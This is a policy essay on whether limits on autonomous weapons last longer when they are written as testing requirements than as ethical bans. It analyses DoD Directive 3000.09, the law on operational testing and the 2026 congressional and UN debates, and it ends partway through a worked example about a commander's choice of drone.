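# Writing limits on autonomous weapons as test requirements instead of ethical prohibitions

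## Two ways to write the same limit on autonomous targeting

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. Countries have discussed limits on these weapons at the United Nations since 2014. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a ban before the weapons spread, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). U.S. policy, Directive 3000.09, instead lets the military develop and use autonomous weapons after testing and, for some, high-level approval.

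A limit on autonomous weapons can be written as an ethical prohibition or as a test requirement. An ethical prohibition forbids a weapon or a use because it is wrong, however well the weapon performs. A test requirement forbids fielding a weapon until someone has shown that it meets a stated level of performance in stated conditions. The main argument for the test requirement is that it might last longer than a limit based on conscience, because soldiers want weapons that work and laws and offices already exist to support testing.

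Real proposals often mix test requirements with ethical prohibitions. In *Autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, recommends binding rules against two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. Only the ban on targeting people is an ethical prohibition in the strict sense, because no gain in accuracy would lift it. Engineers could overcome the objection to unpredictable weapons by building sufficiently predictable ones.

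### Who picks the target

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, 2023) contains the official American definitions, which depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the software is. A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further operator input, even if an operator watches the whole flight and can abort it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at one chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself to the target. A target group must be a particular one, such as a specific tank formation or flotilla, and not every tank of a given model.

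The ICRC (2026) uses nearly the same definition of an autonomous weapon. After activation, sensor readings that match a general target profile trigger the strike, so the ICRC concludes that the user cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where.

Anduril, an American defense company, sells a drone called the Altius that can run an entire mission by itself. Yet Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision to attack. On that account, the Altius could operate as an autonomous weapon, but its users run it as a semi-autonomous one. A limit on autonomy may therefore restrict the hardware, or only how the crew may use it.

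### From development to fielding

Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specification. If the contract calls for a seeker that detects a truck at two kilometers, engineers put a truck at that distance and check whether the seeker detects it. Operational testing checks whether ordinary soldiers can fight with the system in realistic conditions, including bad weather and a mock enemy that jams radios and sets out decoys. OpenJurist's *10 USC 139* defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of a weapon's effectiveness and suitability for typical military users.

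In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) as an independent tester inside the Pentagon. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent. The Director's role in developmental testing is only advisory, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, but the military departments must give the office access to their records and data.

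A certification is a formal finding by a named authority that a system has met its requirements and is fit for use. A waiver is official permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. Test requirements tend to come with both. One official certifies that the weapon passed, and another, usually more senior, can approve it even if it has not.

A large American weapon program begins with studies and early prototypes that reduce the main technical risks. Officials then decide at Milestone B whether to start formal development. The contractor builds the weapon, engineers run developmental tests, and the factory begins low-rate initial production, a small run that gives testers real units to work with. Soldiers take those units through initial operational testing, under a plan that the Director has approved in writing. Section 4171 of govinfo's *Title 10*, the part of the US Code on the armed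 forces, bars the program from going beyond low-rate production until that testing is complete and Congress has the Director's report on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon effective and suitable for combat. Computer simulation alone does not count as operational testing. Fielding, a separate step, makes the weapon available for operational use. Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories also need senior review, in which three top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding.

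Section 4171 holds back full production of a weapon but does not prevent earlier fielding. If the department decides to put the weapon into operational use before then, the Director must report as soon as practicable afterwards, and troops can receive the weapon in the meantime. A rule of the form "no fielding until" is stricter.

### One drone, two rules

A government may be uneasy about letting a small attack drone choose its own targets as it flies ahead of a ground unit, looks for enemy military vehicles and dives on them. The government could write an ethical prohibition on any attack that a person has not approved. Or it could write a test requirement that bars units from fielding the drone until testers have shown, with 95% confidence and in realistic trials, that its false engagement rate is below 1 in 1,000.

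The prohibition is short, but it demands more than semi-autonomy does, because an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a whole group of targets at once. Just Security describes a case in which this difference would matter. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The Pentagon's definition of a target group leaves it unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. A rule requiring approval for each attack would forbid this unless somebody approved the attack on each tank.

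In the test requirement, a false engagement is an attack on something or someone that the weapon's users did not mean it to attack. The rule has to specify that the rate is per attack, because a drone flies over many more vehicles than it attacks, and the same rate per vehicle seen would be far more lenient. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, the system would pass by luck no more than one time in twenty. Passing takes about 3,000 trial attacks without a false engagement. "Realistic trials" ties the result to an operating envelope, meaning the terrain, weather, targets and enemy countermeasures for which testers have tried the system and officials have approved it. A low error rate over open desert is poor evidence of how the system will perform in a snowy village.

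Both rules would stop an early model of the drone from attacking on its own. Suppose its software mistakes buses for troop carriers in 20 of every 1,000 trial attacks, and the drone loses its radio link behind the first ridge and then attacks without approval. The prohibition forbids those attacks because nobody approved them, and the test requirement keeps the drone out of service because its error rate is twenty times the limit.

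The two rules lead to different outcomes for a later model. Testers have now run 10,000 trial attacks, with jamming and decoys, and recorded one false engagement. In combat, the enemy jams the radio link, so no operator can approve an attack. The test requirement still lets the drone attack, but the prohibition grounds it. A commander under fire would see grounding the drone as a pure loss, because the army has good reason to trust it.

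A test can fail a system that the prohibition allows. If a tired operator watches a grainy screen and approves whatever the drone proposes, the prohibition is satisfied even if many of the targets turn out to be buses. A test that scored the operator and the drone together would fail them. Paul Scharre recalls a similar case in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. Humans were in the loop both times, but automation had contributed to their not understanding what the system was doing.

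### What it means for a limit to last

A limit is durable if it still changes what armed forces deploy after a change of government, a war, a technical advance, or the loss of the office that enforces it. A limit that withstands one of these pressures may not withstand another.

A new government can rewrite whatever its predecessor signed. Directive 3000.09 was issued in 2012 and stayed in force through two changes of party in the White House before its reissue in 2023. In June 2026, the President told the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The White House memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security.

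Thorough trials of the drone might take a year, but in wartime the brigade wants it this month. The directive allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

Technical progress strains the prohibition more than the test requirement. As the drone improves, it would get more of the forbidden attacks right, so the prohibition becomes harder to justify. The same progress helps the drone pass its test, and no rule has to be repealed. But progress can also undermine a test requirement, because each software update gives soldiers a slightly different weapon from the one that passed.

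Test requirements seem most vulnerable to the loss of the office that enforces them. An inspector with access to the drone can check fairly quickly whether it waits for approval before it attacks, but telling an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100 takes test ranges, targets, instruments and trained staff. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the operational test office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The testing statute could stay in force unchanged, with too few people left to carry it out.

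Survival on paper is therefore a weak sign of durability. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 in the 2023 reissue and gained a flowchart and a working group. Yet Breaking Defense (2023) found that the reissue imposed no major new limitations on developing autonomous weapons, and that its main effect was to turn a vague review into a usable procedure. That may well be an improvement, but it doesn't show whether the directive has ever kept a weapon out of service. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, so outsiders cannot count approvals and refusals. Settling the question would require evidence that the rule led a military to drop, delay or change a weapon it wanted.

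### Wording and legal rank

Whatever its wording, a limit's durability depends a good deal on its legal rank, which is whether a government writes it as a contract clause, policy memo, directive, statute or treaty. A President needs Congress to change a statute, but one official's signature can change a directive. When the Deputy Secretary of Defense approved the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the new text dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. This edit needed no vote, though it was harmless because the new text defines an operator as a person.

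Wording and rank vary independently, in the sense that each wording exists at each rank.

| | Policy | Binding law |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical prohibition | Human control of nuclear launch in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | 1997 Mine Ban Treaty |
| Test requirement | Test clauses of Directive 3000.09 | Section 4171 of Title 10 |

A fair comparison of test requirements and prohibitions holds legal rank fixed and varies the wording, or holds the wording fixed and varies the rank. Section 4171, a test requirement in force since 1989, is more firmly established than a prohibition that exists only as a policy statement, but this may be entirely because it is a statute.

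In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law, along with criteria for testing. The same draft would flatly prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. If both provisions became law, the test requirement and the prohibition would have the same legal status from the same year, although they would cover very different weapons.

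Rank and wording can still affect each other. In November 2026, the 128 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which the talks on autonomous weapons take place, could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). JURIST attributed the outcome to American and Russian opposition in the headline of *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The failure suggests that a prohibition may have trouble reaching high rank when powerful militaries object to it, though it is not evidence about durability, because no ban came into force. If test requirements get into law more easily, their wording gives them an indirect advantage that a comparison at equal rank would hide.

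### The argument in four premises

The claim that a limit will last longer as a test requirement, with nothing important lost in the translation, rests on four premises:

1. Militaries want what the tests measure.
2. Law and an independent office stand behind testing.
3. Tests can show that a system is safe enough.
4. Passing the test secures what the prohibition protected.

Scharre comes close to stating the premise about what militaries want. He thinks they will need rules for AI because they will want their weapons to work as intended, not because autonomy is inherently illegal or unethical. But an army might want a reliable drone and still resent the year of trials needed to prove its reliability. It might also care much more about missing tanks than about burning buses, and an error rate that counts only false engagements leaves out the missed tanks.

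The premise about law and the independent office introduces legal rank into the argument. It describes an advantage that testing has in the United States today because Congress passed certain statutes. Congress could give a prohibition the same statutory backing and create a comparable inspectorate.

Those two premises concern whether the limit lasts, and the other two concern whether it remains the same limit. To judge the drone safe enough, testers need trials that resemble the war it will fight, but the enemy will be trying to create conditions the trials didn't cover. Even a flawless record would not establish the last premise, because the ICRC objects to the loss of human control and judgment in decisions over life and death. When the jammed drone correctly identifies an enemy truck and kills the driver, it has made no false engagement, but no person decided on that attack. Someone who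 thinks the lack of a human decision was always what made such attacks wrong can accept the first three premises and still want the ban.

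## What US policy now requires of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the main American rule on autonomous weapons, and its latest public version dates from January 2023. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, the President gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No new text seems to have appeared by early December, when Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a new drone command without mentioning an update. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it.

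### Tests and judgments

Some clauses of the directive call for tests, whose results someone else could check, while others rely on officials' judgment. The Department of Defense applies both kinds of clauses to semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

| Clause | Type | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Verify and validate hardware and software | Test | The service developing the weapon |
| Run realistic trials against an enemy that adapts | Test | The service, plus the operational test office for programs it oversees |
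| Finish each attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or consult the operator | Test | The service, plus the operational test office for programs it oversees |
| Retest after changes | Test | The service, as the operational test office directs |
| Reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" | Test without a stated pass mark | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of thresholds |
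| Allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Judgment | Senior reviewers, for weapons that need senior review |
| Follow the AI ethical principles | Mostly judgment | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Pentagon's chief AI officer write the criteria |

Verification checks that engineers built the weapon to its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the weapon's purpose. Under the retesting clause, any software change made after initial operational testing must be tested to confirm that it has not degraded critical safety features. If an update gives a drone a new operating state, such as a new way of searching for targets, testers must find out how the drone behaves in that state. A bigger change may require repeating the operational test of the whole system.

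The directive defines an unintended engagement as any false engagement, or any collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It sets no maximum rate for these. It calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work and for "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements, and it adds that minimizing failures does not mean never attacking. That last point is reasonable, since a weapon could avoid every unintended engagement by never firing. But the directive is only part of a test requirement, because it describes the test conditions and leaves the passing score to somebody else, who could loosen it without changing the directive. A full requirement would include the score, for example by barring a drone until its false engagement rate is below 1 in 1,000.

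Independent evaluation is also not guaranteed. The testing clauses apply to every program, but the operational test office evaluates only the weapons under its oversight. For the rest, the service that wants the weapon may also evaluate it.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting, according to a 2016 U.S. statement at the United Nations reported by Just Security. Some of the requirements around it can still be tested. The controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the weapon's status and include clear steps for switching functions on and off. A tester can check these requirements by watching a soldier use the controls, but can't measure whether the resulting level of human involvement is appropriate.

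The five AI ethical principles also vary in how testable they are. Under the "governable" principle, people must be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which testers can check by trying to turn it off. The "equitable" principle commits the department only to an effort, "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". The directive requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the chief AI officer to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements", but sets no deadline.

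The 2023 reissue of the directive kept both the test language and the ethical language, so at the directive level the first has not yet outlasted the second. The test language includes the aim of minimizing "the probability and consequences of failures," which the Federation of American Scientists quoted from the 2012 original. The ethical language, a standard of human judgment, was already in use by 2016.

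### Senior review

Senior review comes on top of testing. Unless an exemption applies, it covers even weapons that have an autonomous mode alongside a semi-autonomous one and older weapons that engineers have modified to pick their own targets. The process runs as follows:

1. The service, defense agency or Special Operations Command behind the weapon works out whether it needs review. A working group of officials, including one from the operational test office, can advise. If the weapon is exempt, somebody should document why, before development and again before fielding.
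2. Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
3. The developers build and test the weapon.
4. Before fielding, it needs approval from the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman again, and from the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in place of the one for Research and Engineering.

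At the development stage, the three officials must verify seven points. The design must allow for human judgment, keep attacks within the intended time and area, account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and limit the chance and consequences of failure. The developers must also have a testing plan, a plan for following the ethical principles, and a preliminary legal review.

The fielding stage also has seven points, which concern the finished weapon. Its controls, training and doctrine must have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. Safety and cybersecurity features must be in place, along with a way to monitor changes in how and where troops use the weapon. The legal review must be complete.

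Under the directive, testing must have "demonstrated" that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behavior, but it need only "assess" reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions, to a degree that fits the consequences of a mistake. The three officials would presumably refuse a weapon that had tested badly, but the directive leaves that decision to them. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent, doesn't sign at either stage.

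A later version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those originally reviewed and the approval no longer covers it. The policy does not specify how much difference is substantial, which will matter a great deal for a drone that gets new software every month.

Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for the urgent-need waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set an end date, and Human Rights Watch counts the waiver among the policy's significant loopholes. But the waiver clause covers the senior approvals and doesn't mention the separate section that requires testing. A weapon with a waiver must therefore still be tested, although three senior officials no longer have to review the results before troops get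 it.

### Two weapons on the flowchart

The directive's flowchart has four questions for sorting weapons. A yes to any of them sends a weapon to the ordinary acquisition rules, and four noes send it to senior review:

- Does an earlier approval cover the weapon, or will troops use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
- Is it an operator-supervised system that defends bases or crewed vehicles against incoming objects, such as missiles, when attacks come too fast or in too great a number?
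- Is it an operator-supervised system that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects?
- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming, for instance) against objects?

The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives on it. In the earlier versions that Just Security describes, an operator piloted the drone and gave up control only for the final dive. The guidance system could keep following the selected target even if the radio link failed. Because a person had picked the target, the Switchblade is exempt from senior review, but it still has to meet the directive's testing clauses.

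The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys enemy radars. If the US Army wanted to develop and field its own version, the weapon would need senior review. No earlier approval covers it, as far as is publicly known. It isn't semi-autonomous, because its users send it to look for radars in general instead of selecting a particular one. The two defensive exemptions don't apply because it is used to attack, and the last exemption doesn't apply because it carries explosives.

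Before development, the reviewers would want to see how the design confines the weapon to one area and what it does when it finds no radar there. They would also have to consider risks to non-targets, such as the radars at a civilian airport. Before fielding, they would look for trials in which the mock enemy switched its radars off or set out decoy transmitters. If the Army later wanted the weapon to attack radio masts as well, it would probably have to go through review again from the start.

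The Harpy also shows that the directive applies to autonomous weapons whether or not they use modern AI. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports a defense official's statement that not every autonomous weapon will use AI.

Whether a weapon needs senior review can depend on how the military intends to use it, even when the hardware is identical. If the Army launched its Harpy only at a radar that an operator had selected, using tactics that made other radars unlikely to be in view, the weapon could qualify as semi-autonomous and be exempt. Anduril's Altius could also qualify if its users make the final decision to attack. Commanders need approval to later use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that would end its exemption. But a service could buy thousands of drones capable of autonomous attack without senior review if it intended to keep that capability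 switched off.

### What the directive does not require

The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, the directive does not ban any autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The directive requires human judgment over the use of force. It does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who selects or approves each target, and that phrase does not appear in it. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment here means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who sends an approved drone into a valley for an hour, knowing what the drone does and what else is in the valley, could meet this standard without seeing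 any of the targets.

Officials have recently encouraged the second belief. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's text contradicts this. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator input after activation, and it lays out how to get one approved. The official may have been describing current practice, which could change without breaking any rule. Or the official may have counted the person who launches the weapon as being in the loop, in which case the assurance would cover nearly every weapon, including the Harpy.

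Just Security takes the directive to mean that the military doesn't currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons. This also goes beyond the text, which makes authorization depend on a review whose outcomes are secret. The only evidence that the United States has an ethical prohibition on machines choosing whom to kill is statements to the press, which have less authority than even a directive.

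### What is known of its use

In 2019, seven years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to trigger the review, or those that were had received waivers. A Congressional Research Service report from the same year, which Lawfare cites, also identified no weapon that had undergone the review.

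Neither explanation gives much reason to think the review works as a limit. The review has never applied to a weapon, so it hasn't directly stopped one. It might have had an indirect effect if program managers kept their weapons semi-autonomous to avoid having to get three high-level signatures. But no public evidence shows that this happened, and managers may have had other reasons to keep an operator involved, such as doubts about the technology.

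Officials have said less since then. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

Congress has responded by demanding information. It did so in three successive defense authorization acts, the yearly laws that set defense policy:

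| Act | What the Pentagon must tell Congress |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | Any change to the directive, within 30 days, with the reasons |
| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | A yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Any waiver issued under the directive |

The defense committees may therefore know by now whether the directive has changed and whether any weapon has passed review, but the public doesn't. The law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when the Deputy Secretary waives senior review, but only a directive requires the review itself. If the Pentagon abolished the review, it would have to tell Congress within 30 days, and would then have no waivers to report. The Senate's draft defense bill would put some of the directive's testing protocols into law, according to NOTUS.

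### What an update could change

The June memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also for rigorous testing, so it could justify a looser directive or a stricter one. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, feared a looser one. In a letter of June 12, he asked the Defense Secretary how the new text would prevent friendly fire and civilian harm. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident on an ally's territory, hoping the ally would then close its bases or airspace to American forces. A week later, he told NOTUS that he had received no answer.

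Gallego argues from military self-interest, citing the safety of American troops and their access to bases, which a general might care about whatever he or she thought of the ethics of autonomous weapons. Horowitz also relies on self-interest, but he told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the update because he trusted the military to put reliability first. He wanted Congress to pass a law that keeps humans central to decisions about force. In effect, he would leave the directive's tests to the Pentagon's own incentives and protect the human judgment clause by statute, which is nearly the reverse of the idea that the test requirement is the part worth writing down.

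An update could weaken the directive without removing any tests. Fielding currently includes putting a prototype into operational use. If a new definition excluded prototypes, a service could send thousands of them to war without senior review. An update could also extend the waiver from approvals to testing. The new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by October 2027, and Vincent reports that its planners want powers to buy weapons much as the services do. The 2023 text requires the services, Special Operations Command, and the defense agencies and field activities to submit weapons for review. It would need an amendment to require the same of the new command.

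The dispute over definitions may matter more than any of these edits. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that people apply the directive too narrowly, to the drone or missile that hits the target. Software used earlier in the targeting process can already combine sensor feeds and assign targets across many drones at once, and may soon decide what to strike without an operator. Bondar and Mande would therefore treat such software as an autonomous weapon system in its own right whenever it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

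The 2023 text already defines autonomous weapons by function, which helps their case. But it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so the owner of a targeting program could easily argue that the directive doesn't cover it. Suppose a program picks 50 targets and sends a simple guided missile to each. Each missile, judged alone, looks semi-autonomous or not autonomous at all, because it flies to a target it was given. But no person chose the targets, and a review of only the missiles would miss that choice, which is the decision the directive exists to govern.

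Bondar and Mande go too far when they add that the directive should cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, because that would include much military software, such as programs that route fuel trucks. Their narrower test, whether the software selects and engages targets, is easier to defend. But it leaves out programs that only recommend targets to a person, even if that person approves every target without looking. Gallego's questions also covered those programs.

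A wider definition would not necessarily make the policy stricter. Bondar and Mande want the military to experiment with autonomy now, and they warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Just Security prefers a modest revision, with clearer limits on what counts as a target group and a decision on where AI planning agents belong. The wider definition would also give testers much more work. They can test a drone by flying it at dummy trucks on a range, but a program that commands hundreds of different weapons has a far larger operating envelope, which changes whenever somebody connects a new sensor or drone.

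## Whether militaries want the reliability that tests demand

A test requirement seems to hold weapons to a standard of reliability that soldiers already want, and to add only some time and money for trials. If commanders think the reliability is worth the time and money, they will defend the rule themselves, whatever they believe about the ethics of autonomy. In *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) describe the one question that matters to commanders as "what will actually work in battle, and what won't". Both men have run the operational test office, so they have a professional stake in that answer.

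In 2020, Avril Haines, Gabrielle Chefitz and Michèle Flournoy, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, similarly argued that robust testing of machine-learning systems would increase trust in them and so get them into service sooner, according to *Building Trust Through Testing*, a summary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. An operator who can't predict what a system will do may leave it switched off. Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?* (2020) also links trust to people's willingness to use autonomous systems, but adds that the military had done too little research on the subject.

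Flournoy and her co-authors thought existing tests were inadequate. They wanted a new coordinating body and a testing framework that varied with the risk, according to CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*. At the launch, Jane Pinelis, a Pentagon testing official, described a fear inside the department that testing could become a "bottleneck". CSET's *Former National Security Leaders Want DOD to Work More Collaboratively* reports that Flournoy shared the concern and warned that the United States could lose its technical lead if it failed to balance thoroughness and speed. Their claim that testing speeds up deployment therefore depends on the Pentagon being able to test quickly.

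Soldiers may also trust a weapon for reasons other than the reliability that testers measure. They usually need convincing that new equipment is reliable, according to an article in War on the Rocks, but the article recommends winning them over partly through better user interfaces. A clearer screen could increase soldiers' trust in a drone without making it any less likely to hit a bus by mistake.

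The trust in the military that Michael Horowitz expressed to NOTUS rests on the same self-interest. If the services always put reliability first, they would run the trials without being told to, and a test requirement would hardly be necessary. The rule matters when someone wants speed more than reliability. A program manager with a delivery date and a sergeant who has to walk underneath the drone can easily disagree about another six months of trials. A more plausible premise is that enough people in the military want reliability often enough to keep the rule in force and object when someone skips it.

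*Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a Cipher Brief essay by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, goes further and calls the conflict between safety and performance a "false dichotomy". It responds to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which also argued partly from reliability. The essay proposes that testers score each model statistically against the conditions of a particular mission and approve it only for that use, following the standard in Directive 3000.09.

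The title refers to a 1990 film in which a Soviet captain turns off the safety features on his torpedoes to gain a tactical edge, and destroys his own submarine. The example is awkward for anyone who expects self-interest to protect safety rules, because the captain presumably wanted torpedoes that worked and turned the safety features off anyway. Accuracy and safety may well go together in a finished weapon, but proving either takes time, which a commander in a fight may not have. The author would also never let AI control the nuclear silos, however smart it becomes and whatever the tests show.

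### Gallego's six questions

Senator Gallego's June 2026 letter about the update to Directive 3000.09 is a good example of recasting ethical demands as military interests. For each of Gallego's questions, the last column below gives an ethical demand that it could replace. These demands are reconstructions and do not appear in the letter.

| What Gallego asks | Military interest | Ethical demand it could replace |
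|---|---|---|
| How will the update prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and AI targeting advice? | Keeping American troops alive | No machine may decide whom to kill |
| Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use autonomous weapons incidents to undermine American access to allied territory? | Keeping bases and flight routes | Do not expose bystanders to a weapon for military convenience |
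| How is the Pentagon balancing rapid adoption against enemy manipulation meant to cause friendly fire or civilian harm? | Denying the enemy a way to turn the weapon | Do not give lethal power to a machine that nobody can fully control |
| What safeguards protect civilians in host nations? | Keeping the host government's support | Do not kill the innocent |
| Have allies been briefed on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often? | Keeping allies' trust | Do not bring these weapons into a country without its informed consent |
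| Who is responsible for reducing and responding to civilian harm, and does the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group have dedicated staff for it? | Learning from accidents | Somebody must answer for every civilian death |

Only some of these interests can become test requirements. Testers could measure friendly fire by mixing friendly vehicles in with the targets, and they could hire a team to try to fool the weapon. Host-nation civilians could be another category in the same trials. But briefing an ally is diplomacy, and assigning staff to investigate civilian deaths is a management decision, so about half of Gallego's letter can't be turned into an error rate.

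Gallego also has an ethical argument that he left out of the letter. He told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill people, and therefore easier to go to war. Better test results would not address that worry, because a reliable autonomous weapon would, if anything, make war more tempting than an unreliable one.

### Who pays for a mistake

Friendly fire and failed missions hurt commanders. They lose troops, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and the survivors may stop trusting the weapon. Commanders are hurt much less when a drone hits a foreign family's car, because the family can't vote in American elections or refuse to serve in the next operation. A military that tests only for the failures that hurt it could therefore end up with a weapon that is safe for its own side but still dangerous to civilians.

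The same mistake often causes both friendly-fire and civilian deaths. A drone that confuses buses with enemy troop carriers will probably confuse some friendly trucks with them too, so engineers who fix its vision to protect soldiers will also protect bus passengers. But an army has cheaper ways to protect its own soldiers. It could put a radio beacon on every friendly vehicle and program the drone to avoid the beacons. This would sharply reduce friendly fire but leave the buses in as much danger as before.

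Gallego's argument about bases is another reply, since a military that kills civilians can lose something it needs. The argument works best where the victims' government has something to withdraw. When asking about safeguards, Gallego mentioned only "host nation civilians", and a country at war with the United States doesn't host American forces. When American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran in 2026, reportedly because of outdated data, Iran had no American base to close. Allied governments might still react to deaths in a third country, but that pressure is weaker and slower than an order to leave a base.

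### Cheap drones and urgent wars

A military that fires a few hundred expensive missiles has good reason to make sure each one works. That reason is weaker in the war in Ukraine, where a unit can send more drones if a third of a batch crashes. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them every month.

A military can afford more misses when its drones are cheap, but a false engagement is just as deadly. Large numbers also multiply rare mistakes. At the false engagement rate of 1 in 1,000 from the earlier example, 100,000 attacks a month would produce about 100 false engagements. But cheap drones are easier to test, since 3,000 trial attacks would be far too expensive with cruise missiles but are reasonable with small drones. Low prices therefore weaken the case for testing whether a drone usually hits its target,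 but the case for testing what else it hits remains about as strong as before.

Urgency is a harder problem. Suppose a unit makes 100 attacks a month and can have a drone that works 70% of the time today or one that works 99% of the time in two years. The early drone would score 1,680 hits before the better one arrived. The better drone would then score 29 more hits a month than the early one, so it would need almost five more years to catch up, and few commanders in a war plan that far ahead.

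The benefits of autonomy also give militaries a reason to accept less reliable weapons. Most drones are useless once the enemy cuts their link to the operator, and it can take three to six people to carry out a single strike with a small piloted drone. An army short of pilots and under heavy jamming could gain a lot from a mediocre autonomous drone.

But knowing that the drone works 70% of the time requires trials. Without them, the real figure might be 20%, and it might fall further once the enemy learns what confuses the software. Flournoy made this point at the 2020 launch, saying that "the adversary gets a vote" and calling for teams that attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. Urgency can justify shorter trials, or fielding an early version while trials of the next one continue, but it is a poor reason to skip trials entirely, because then nobody knows how well the weapon works.

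A rival's weapons make waiting even riskier. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any American policy must account for what adversaries are doing. At CSIS, Bondar and Mande write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. But they also write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, although Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U, so Russia's lead may be smaller than their first claim suggests. They call for experiments on American training grounds to systematically evaluate how the software behaves and where it fails, which is much closer to demanding more testing than to arguing for skipping it.

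### When the same commander would waive the test

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brigade can have an untested drone now or wait a year for trials and repairs. It gets the improved drone at the end of the year in either case, so the commander has to decide only whether to use the untested one until then. Of the 100 attacks the brigade would make with it that year, 70 would hit the enemy, 20 nothing, 8 civilians and 2 the brigade's own troops.

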